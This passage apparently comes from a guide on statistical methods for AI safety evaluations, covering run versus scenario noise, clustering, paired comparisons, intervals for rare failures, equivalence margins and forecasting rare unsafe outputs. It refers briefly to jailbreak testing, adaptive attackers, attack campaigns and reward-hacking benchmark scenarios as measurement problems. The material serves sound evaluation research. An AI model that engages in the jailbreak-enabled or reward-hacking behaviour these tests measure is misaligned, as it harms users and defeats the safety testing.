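How much repetition helps depends on the ratio of run noise to scenario noise. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They ran each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. They call 1 + E[σ²]/Var(x) the variance ceiling because it is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score. The median ceiling across models was 1.34, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. For the model with the most run noise, it would narrow the interval by 23%. The gains are limited because on about 80% of the problems a model either passed all five times or failed all five times.

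Model A's ceiling is 2.1, so its interval can be at most 31% narrower. Zhou and colleagues' figures come from coding problems run at a low temperature of 0.3. They warn that run noise would be larger at the higher temperatures common elsewhere, so the 14% figure is not a reliable guide for safety tests.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same label in all five runs. This looks more like model A than model B, with a large group of stable scenarios and a smaller group whose outcomes vary between runs. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, though Larsen sorted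 the prompts into categories by keyword.

Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient, because a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the label from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. This is a good argument for repeated sampling when the aim is to identify dangerous prompts, but a weaker one when the aim is to estimate an average over 876 prompts. Some of the label changes between runs cancel out in the average, and with one run per prompt the ordinary standard error already includes the remaining variation.

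New scenarios cost more than new runs, since someone has to write and check them. If a scenario costs c_s to produce and a run costs c_r, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget uses

K* = √( (E[σ²] / Var(x)) × (c_s / c_r) )

runs per scenario. If scenarios are free, one run of each is best: 1,000 scenarios run once give model A a standard error of 0.7 points, against 1.6 for 100 scenarios run ten times. If a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the best number for model A is about 10. The optimum is fairly flat. Five runs instead of ten would widen the interval by less than 3% at the same total cost, while a single run would widen it by about 32%.

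Two or three runs per scenario are worth doing even where they add little precision, because a tester can't tell models A and B apart with only one run per scenario. With K runs, the average of s(1 − s) × K/(K − 1) over the scenarios estimates E[σ²]. Subtracting 1/K of that estimate from the observed variance of the scenario scores gives an estimate of Var(x). Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark.

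### Clusters and the bootstrap

Runs of the same scenario form a cluster, meaning that their results tend to resemble each other. The share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²]), measures how strong this resemblance is. Treating all nK runs as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ). For model A, ρ is 0.47, so ten runs per scenario give a factor of 2.3, which accounts for the difference between the standard errors of 0.7 and 1.6 points. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74 on their benchmark. With five runs per scenario, that predicts a factor of 2.0, close to the 2.05 they measured.

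They also found that the same pooled interval was about twice as wide as necessary for readers who care only about those 99 problems. If the goal is to measure performance on the benchmark itself, the choice of scenarios adds no noise, and the variance is E[σ²]/(nK). For model A, the 1,000 runs therefore give a standard error of 0.5 points on these 100 scenarios and 1.6 points on scenarios of the same kind in general. The pooled formula gives 0.7, which is too large for the first and too small for the second.

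Scenarios can form clusters as well. A safety benchmark may contain one harmful request in five phrasings or several languages, or a dozen agent tasks in one simulated office. Gray Swan's 25 reward-hacking scenarios share 11 environments, so they may carry less information than 25 unrelated ones. The remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists have used for a long time:

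SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scenarios i and j in the same cluster. If a model tends to do badly on all the scenarios in one cluster and well on all those in another, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If scenarios in a cluster are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel. If they are perfectly alike, each cluster counts as a single observation.

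Miller compared the two standard errors using results from Anthropic's models on three tests.

| Test | What forms a cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | Questions on one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | Translations of one question | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | Questions on one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

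DROP and RACE-H have the same structure, yet clustering triples the standard error of one and hardly affects the other. Testers therefore have to calculate the correction separately for each benchmark, even similar ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of Miller's paper, recommends clustering by whatever unit the test's makers selected independently. If a safety benchmark has five phrasings of each request, the unit is the request.

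The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. A computer draws n scenarios at random from the benchmark's n scenarios, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs of each scenario it draws, calculates the score and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores form a 95% confidence interval. If the scenarios are clustered, the computer draws whole clusters instead. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses 2,000 rounds and redraws its short stories within each topic, so that every round has the same mix of topics.

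If a bootstrap keeps the list of scenarios fixed and redraws only the runs within each one, its interval covers only run noise. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many questions because the formula is enough. It is more useful for complicated scores, but it can fail there too. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, studied quantities such as the share of problems a model would solve at least once in many tries. In simulations, a simple bootstrap that takes each problem's observed success rate as its true rate produced intervals that missed the true value too often in 41 of 135 settings.

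The same weakness affects estimates of the chance of at least one failure over many attempts, which matters for jailbreaks. A scenario that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of showing no failures in ten runs. When that happens, the bootstrap gives the scenario a failure rate of zero in every round, although an attacker who tries hundreds of times will probably succeed. Ye concludes that the data support only a lower bound on rates over many more attempts than the testers made.

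### Paired comparison

Two models that face the same scenarios share some of the scenario noise. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard scenarios, both unsafe rates go up, and the gap between them changes less than either rate. A paired comparison uses this. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each scenario and calculates the standard error of the average difference d:

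SE(gap) = √(Var(d) / n) = √(SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2r × SE_X × SE_Y).

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scenario scores. Without the last term, this is the formula for two models tested on separate sets of scenarios. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. If the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the standard error of the gap by 16%, and one of 0.7 reduces it by 45%. At 0.5 the variance halves, which is worth as much as doubling the number of scenarios. (Miller's worked example for a correlation of 0.5 says that the variance falls by a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

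Those correlations come mostly from tests of ability, where hard questions tend to be hard for all models. Safety failures may be more specific to each developer's training. Pairing does not improve precision when comparing models A and B, because B is equally likely to fail on every scenario, so its failures are uncorrelated with A's. Testers can still try pairing without extra runs if both models ran on the same scenarios and the scenario-level results were kept.

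A worked example shows the difference it can make. Models X and Y each run once on the same 100 scenarios, with these results:

| | Y unsafe | Y safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X unsafe | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| X safe | 3 | 75 | 78 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

X's unsafe rate is 22% and Y's is 13%, a gap of 9 points. If the tester ignores the pairing, the gap has a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 19.5. Because the paired results have a correlation of 0.51, accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error to 3.8 points and narrows the interval to 1.6 to 16.4. The same 200 runs therefore show a statistically significant difference only when the analysis accounts for the pairing.

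McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired yes/no results. It uses only the 15 scenarios where the two models differ (12 + 3), because the other 85 don't favour either model. If X and Y were equally safe, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go against either model, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur 3.5% of the time. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 9%.

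McNemar's test needs one verdict per model and scenario. Testers who ran each scenario ten times do better to work with the differences in scenario failure rates, because a majority vote would record a scenario that fails in 30% of runs as a pass. The test also assumes that scenarios are independent, so five phrasings of one request must not count as five independent scenarios. Comparisons where one or both models rarely fail need the methods for small counts.

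Pairing doesn't guarantee a clear ranking. Zhou and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, with the same resampled problems for every model, and still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their 16-model leaderboard at the 95% level. The top three models were among those they couldn't separate.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most likely next word, but it doesn't remove scenario noise. Miller shows that it can also convert run noise into scenario noise, which repeated runs can't reduce. Testers who use this setting sometimes report one run per scenario as if no uncertainty remained.

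Suppose a model answers each scenario in one word, either complying or refusing, and its probability of complying is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 across scenarios. The variance between scenarios, Var(x), is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs, E[σ²], is 1/6, so the total with one run per scenario is 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so x is 1 for half the scenarios and 0 for the other half. This removes the variance between runs but raises Var(x) to 1/4, leaving the total for a single run unchanged. More runs per scenario would reduce the total towards 1/12 at the normal temperature, but at temperature zero it would stay at 1/4.

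Testing at temperature zero can also make the score wrong. If model B answers in one word and complies 5% of the time on every scenario, it would always refuse at temperature zero, because refusal is its likelier answer. Its measured compliance rate would be 0%, while its customers, who use the normal setting, would still see 5%. The effect on longer answers is less predictable, since choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't always lead to the most common overall outcome, but temperature still affects the rate. The models in Larsen's experiment complied least often at the highest temperature, 3.0% of the time, possibly because their answers were less coherent. Miller therefore advises testers to leave the temperature alone unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

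Even at temperature zero, a model's answers can vary between runs. In Larsen's experiment, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label across five runs at temperature zero. Some of these changes came from the judge's inconsistency, which alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial models also vary at temperature zero. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the main reason is that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with the load, which outside testers can't control.

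Evaluators can't choose the temperature for some models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI doesn't let users set it for GPT-5. The researchers instead ran the model three times on the same 43 tasks. The success rate stayed close to 96%, although the number of valid answers differed between runs on 10 of the tasks.

When the whole answer is one word, testers can remove run noise by reading the probability the model assigns to that word, which gives x directly without sampling. Few safety tests have one-word answers, because testers usually need to assess a long answer or a series of actions.

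### Fixed benchmarks and wider populations

Whether an error bar should include scenario noise depends on the quantity being estimated. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full NIST report AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. An error bar for benchmark accuracy should include only run noise, while one for generalized accuracy should include scenario noise as well. They tested 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks and found that the usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

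NIST's report also recommends considering a third method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, applied to safety, it assumes

log( x / (1 − x) ) = a + b,

where a belongs to the AI model and b to the scenario. A model with a = −3 fails about 5% of the time on a scenario of average difficulty (b = 0) and 27% of the time on one with b = 2. The analyst doesn't estimate each b separately, but assumes that they follow a bell curve and estimates its width. Since all 22 models answer the same questions, each model's results help to estimate how hard the questions are for the others. On NIST's data, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, with similar scores.

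The method also separates the two kinds of noise. The 22 models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. They were more consistent on each table question than on each validity question, but the table questions differed more from one another. The difficulty estimates can also help check a benchmark, because a question with an extreme estimate may be faulty.

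*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits mixed models to two safety-related benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, analysing each separately. The models include a separate term for each prompt because the same prompts recur with and without web search and in several runs. However, the gain in precision comes from the models' assumptions, and a bell curve describes Model A's scenarios badly because they fall into two separate groups. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than plain averages, but notes that analysts can check some of them against the data.

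Any calculation that generalises from the tested scenarios to a wider population assumes that they are a random draw from it. Miller imagines an infinite, unseen population of questions, which Anthropic calls a "question universe". Real benchmarks are rarely random samples. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items and 7.0% used nothing else. More than half chose at least some items deliberately to cover a range of cases, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent public problems, dropped one for technical reasons, and describe treating their results as based on a random draw as an idealisation.

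Ye considers the fixed benchmark the right target for reporting performance on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems, since anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same problems. Reporting only the narrower interval for the fixed benchmark is sound if the claim is limited to that benchmark, but a ranking of developers usually implies a claim about the wider population of problems.

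Even without a random draw, the wider interval shows roughly how much the score would move if the same people wrote another set of scenarios in the same way. They can check this by writing a second set. The interval doesn't cover situations they would never think of, so it understates the uncertainty about real use. It is the better default for ranking developers, and testers can easily publish the narrower one next to it. Testers can also make the random-sampling assumption true on a small scale by listing all combinations of harmful request, phrasing, language and tool, then drawing scenarios from the list at random. The interval then applies exactly to that list.

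Random sampling doesn't remove errors that all the scenarios share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) considers the tester's choice of prompt wording, judge and temperature. Another reasonable choice would change the score, and adding scenarios doesn't reduce that variation. In the paper's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they became narrower around a score that was slightly off.

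### Error bars in published results

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Its coding also involved judgement, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were read twice. Still, the 16.0% figure would have to be far too low for significance testing to be normal practice.

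*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 overview, calls the adoption of statistical methods uneven and argues that the necessary tools already exist. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) finds more error bars in developers' charts than before, but most show one standard error to either side, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. If the bars for two separately tested models just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 16%. If their 95% intervals just touch, it is about 0.6%, so two models can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap slightly, and pairing makes this more likely. The safest way to show that one model did better than another is to publish a confidence interval for the difference between them.

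Readers also can't always tell which noise unlabelled error bars include. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic caption, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and points out that it gives neither the type of bar nor the confidence level. Read literally, the caption describes resampling runs while keeping the set of problems fixed, so the bars would cover only run noise.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, is clearer about its method. Its developers ran each benchmark three times and published the standard deviation of the three scores. Almost 90% of these standard deviations were below one point, but they averaged 3.1 points on a benchmark with 100 questions. These figures again measure only run noise. A model that always fails the same 5% of scenarios and always passes the rest would score identically in all three runs. Its reported standard deviation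 would be zero, but its standard error over 100 independently chosen scenarios would be 2.2 points.

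## Rare failures, sample size and claims of equal safety

The usual formula for a standard error uses the observed unsafe rate in place of the true one, which works badly when a model rarely fails. If a model has no failures in 100 runs, the formula gives √(0 × 1 / 100) = 0. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 safe runs don't prove that the model never fails. The bootstrap has the same fault, because every resample of 100 safe runs contains only safe runs. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares how often models refuse prompts in English and in Somali, found two refusal rates of exactly 100%. A bootstrap interval for them would have had no width, so the study used another method and reported 96% to 100%.

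The usual interval is unreliable when a test is expected to produce few failures. If the true unsafe rate is 1% and the runs are independent, 37% of tests with 100 runs will find no failure, and in those tests the interval will miss the true rate. Overall, it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Adding runs helps only if they produce more failures. With a true rate of 0.02%, the interval from a test with 5,000 runs is no more reliable.

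### Intervals for small counts

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, contains the failure rates reasonably compatible with the observed number of failures. If the true rate equaled the upper limit, a test would produce that many failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it equaled the lower limit, a test would produce that many or more only 2.5% of the time. With no failures in n runs, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives 3.6% for n = 100.

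The Wilson interval keeps the bell-curve approximation but calculates the standard error separately at each candidate rate, so it doesn't shrink to nothing at zero. For k failures in n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the updated beliefs follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution contains the true rate with 95% probability, if you accept the prior.

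| Failures in 100 runs | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a one-sided 95% upper limit. After 300 independent runs without a failure, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. (The limits in the table are slightly higher because they leave 2.5% on each side.) FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks. If those attacks were independent draws, up to 0.3% of such attacks could still be universal jailbreaks for either model.

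Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, generated 200 artificial benchmarks for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

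Bowyer and colleagues found the same faults in real results. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the usual intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. They agree that the usual interval is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are no worse on those benchmarks and just as easy to compute.

Their 92.5% probably understates the problem for safety tests, since it averages over rates from 0 to 1, most of which are far from zero. The most extreme rate in their fixed-rate simulations was 95% success, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of 5%. Their preference for Wilson over Clopper–Pearson is also less convincing for rare failures. At a true rate of 1% with 100 runs, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. For someone who wants to avoid declaring a model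 safer than it is, Clopper–Pearson is the better choice despite its extra width.

The Bayesian interval is sensitive to the prior when failures are rare. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives a 50% chance that the model fails in more than half of its runs, which few people would believe of a current flagship model. With no failures in 100 runs, the average estimate of the failure rate after updating is 1/102, or about 1%, largely because of the prior.

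A published "0%" is even harder to interpret without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google's allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. If a developer gives neither the denominator nor the rounding rule, 0% could mean no failures in 20 runs or four failures in 1,000. The paper used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

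### Comparing small counts

Suppose model X has no unsafe runs in 100 and model Y has three. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the three failures this unevenly. If the models are equally safe, each failure is about equally likely to come from either, so all three come from Y about one time in eight (12.3%). All three are equally likely to come from X, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. Y would need six failures to X's none for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the models faced the same 100 scenarios, the exact McNemar's test also gives 0.25, because the results differ in three scenarios and Y fails in all three.

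The ordinary formula for the gap between two rates gives a p-value of about 8%, which is too low with so few failures, while Fisher's test is too cautious. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals based on Fisher's test were needlessly wide, and that 43.5% of them were infinitely wide with three questions per model. They recommend calculating the probability that one model has the lower true rate. If all rates are treated as equally plausible beforehand, the probability that X is safer than Y is 94%. That is a reason to prefer X if the models are otherwise equal, but it is weak support for a published ranking, because the data are consistent with both a large gap and no gap.

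### How many scenarios a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it finds a difference of a given size if the difference exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80%. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the number of runs per model:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²,

where μ is the average of the two rates and δ is the gap between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 2% and 4%, μ is 0.03 and δ is 0.02, so n is about 1,140.

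| True unsafe rates | Independent scenarios per model for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

One model fails twice as often as the other in every row, but halving both failure rates roughly doubles the number of scenarios required. Repeated runs of one scenario add less information than the same number of independent scenarios, as the clustering formulas showed. Pairing, which means testing both models on the same scenarios, reduces the number required. If the results of the 2% and 4% models have a correlation of 0.5, about 600 shared scenarios are enough.

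With only 100 scenarios per model, the power to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% one is about 13% by the same approximation. The observed gap would have to reach about 4.7 percentage points to be significant, more than twice the true gap. A small test that finds a significant difference therefore usually exaggerates it.

Few safety evaluations report their statistical power. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether computer-using agents leak private information, is an exception. Its main study had 117 cases per group and could detect a difference of 11.7 points with 80% power. Its smaller deployment study had 50 cases per group and could detect a difference of 17.2 points. These samples were sufficient to detect the study's main effects, which were much larger, but they would be too small to rank two careful developers.

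In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company lab, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test without failures should change someone's mind. A run of 520 safe responses is about 14 times as probable if a model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time. With failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the same run is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate, which is hardly evidence. Kaur audited eight safety benchmarks on this basis and concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

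Kaur points out that a skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to have the same effect. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how often real attack campaigns succeed against safe and unsafe models. But the calculation shows that even a strong attack cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it succeeds equally often against both.

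### Testing for equal safety

A p-value of 0.25 doesn't show that X and Y are equally safe. An interval for the gap, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −1.2 to 8.5 points, so Y could be slightly safer than X or much less safe. A test with ten runs per model would almost never find a significant difference, so a developer could use it to claim to be as safe as any rival.

To support a claim of equal safety, the tester first fixes an equivalence margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) then reverses the usual assumption by starting from the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin, which the tester must reject in both directions. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that this shifts the burden of proof to whoever claims equivalence. In practice, the tester checks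 whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, using 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and X's unsafe rate is 0.5 points higher than Y's. If the gap has a standard error of 0.7, the interval is 0.5 ± 1.645 × 0.7, or −0.65 to 1.65, which is within the margin, so the models count as equivalent. If the standard error is 1.0, the interval is −1.15 to 2.15, which extends past the margin, so they don't. The gap is far from statistically significant in both cases, so an ordinary test would give "no difference" each time.

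Non-inferiority uses only one of the two tests, which checks whether X is worse than Y by more than the margin. X may be any amount better. In the example above, the verdicts would be the same because they depend on the upper end of the interval. But if X's unsafe rate were 3 points lower than Y's with a standard error of 0.7, X would be non-inferior without being equivalent. Non-inferiority is usually the right test for a developer that claims to be at least as safe as the market leader.

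Proving equivalence takes many scenarios. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of another model, performs as well as the original. For a paired comparison with margin m, Singh's formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m²,

where p_d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. If the models disagree on 14% of items, a 2-point margin requires 2,164 items, a 1-point margin 8,656 and a 3-point margin 962. Singh describes this as 80% power. That is right for non-inferiority, but equivalence requires passing both tests, and two equally good models would pass both only about 60% of the time. For 80%, the 2-point margin needs about 3,000 items.

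Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Almost equal scores can also hide large differences. In one experiment, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, but each got roughly 9% of the questions right that the other got wrong. Two developers' models with the same unsafe rate may likewise fail in different scenarios, so they would not be equally safe for a customer who meets only some of those scenarios.

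### Who sets the margin

The result of an equivalence test often depends on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points and finds that all 12 tested models perform equivalently in the two languages, although four of them had statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points. With a margin of 2 points, at least one of those four would have failed the test.

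Researchers justify their margins in different ways. The translation study set its margin at 3 points on a 100-point scale because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for 3 and 7 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) chose 2 points, which it considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. This last reason is the most relevant to safety, although the size of that difference depends on who makes the decision. A developer with a slightly worse model benefits from a wide margin, and the people who would bear the harm rarely have a say. At a minimum, whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing the results and also publish the conclusions that a few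 other margins would give.

A margin in percentage points is also unsuitable when failures are rare. If X fails 0.1% of the time and Y 1.9%, the two are equivalent within 2 points, although Y fails 19 times as often. About 200 runs per model without a failure would be enough to pass, because the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.5% on each rate. A ratio is a better margin, but it requires many more runs. If both models actually fail equally often, a tester needs about 26 expected failures per model to show that Y fails less than twice as often as X. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that takes about 26,000 independent runs per model.

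Severity matters as well as frequency. A model that insults users in 4% of runs has a higher unsafe rate than one that gives usable instructions for a nerve agent in 0.1%, but the second is far more dangerous. A single unsafe rate that mixes both behaviours will mostly reflect the insults, which are easier to count. Testing each level of severity separately, with its own margin, makes more sense. For the worst harms, one reproducible failure proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, a capability that no number of safe runs can rule out. Testers should investigate that failure whatever the p-value.

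### Extrapolating to failures that tests don't find

If a model answers a million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000, it fails about ten times a day. By the rule of three, testers would need 300,000 runs without a failure to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Several recent papers present methods meant to estimate such rates with less testing.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance, p, that each query in a test gets an unsafe answer, which can be above zero even if the model answered safely. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to predict the highest p in a larger set of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. On a straight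 line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a p of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%.

They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, forecasting from as few as 100 queries to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of 50. A developer can use such a forecast to anticipate a problem, but it is too imprecise to rank two developers whose models differ by a factor of two.

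The method depends on several assumptions:

- Queries in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution.
- The test is large enough to have reached the part of the distribution where the scores follow a straight line.
- Attackers don't adapt their queries to the model's answers.

The third is the least realistic for misuse, and Jones and colleagues name it as a limitation. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes a developer little compute but is often impossible for outsiders who can only see a closed model's answers. In a smaller experiment, they estimated p by sampling 100 or more answers per query. Outsiders could do the same, but it takes much more compute.

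Other methods make failures more common in the test and then correct for it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes importance sampling, in which the tester samples answers from a second distribution that produces the failure more often. The tester then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second distribution. An unsafe answer with a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the original and 10⁻² under the second counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become very unreliable if the second distribution almost never produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce. The tester would then miss that kind entirely or, very occasionally, see one example with an enormous weight.

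Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that look likely to end in a failure. They judge this from the model's internal representations, so the method needs access that developers seldom give to outsiders. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, reports that some earlier estimators often give estimates of zero for the rarest events, while others mostly overestimate them. Two developers who used different estimators could therefore report very different failure rates for equally safe models.

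All of these methods require the tester to know which failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next session will show a previously unseen type of failure. The idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If six types have each appeared once in 500 sessions, the chance that the next session will show a new type is about 1.2%.

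A developer who checks an ordinary upper limit after every batch and stops when it seems low enough will too often stop early. The bound that Li and colleagues derive stays valid however often the developer checks it. Their basic method assumes that test sessions are independent draws from real use, though they extend it to tests with a different mix of tasks. The method bounds the probability of new types of failure without regard to their severity, so there may still be a small chance of a catastrophe even when the bound is low.

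## Many comparisons at once, and rankings

The 5% threshold limits the risk of error in one comparison between two models, but a ranking contains many comparisons. Among m models there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so eight developers with one model each make 28 pairs. If testers compare all of them on 17 benchmarks, the number in Gray Swan's tracker, they run 476 tests. Even if all the models were equally safe on every benchmark, about 5% of these tests, or 24, would be statistically significant.

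The average of 24 is the same however the tests are related, but the chance of at least one false finding is not. If the 28 tests on one benchmark were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76%. They aren't, because each model appears in seven of them. With eight equally safe models and equal standard errors, the chance is about 50%.

### Which tests belong together

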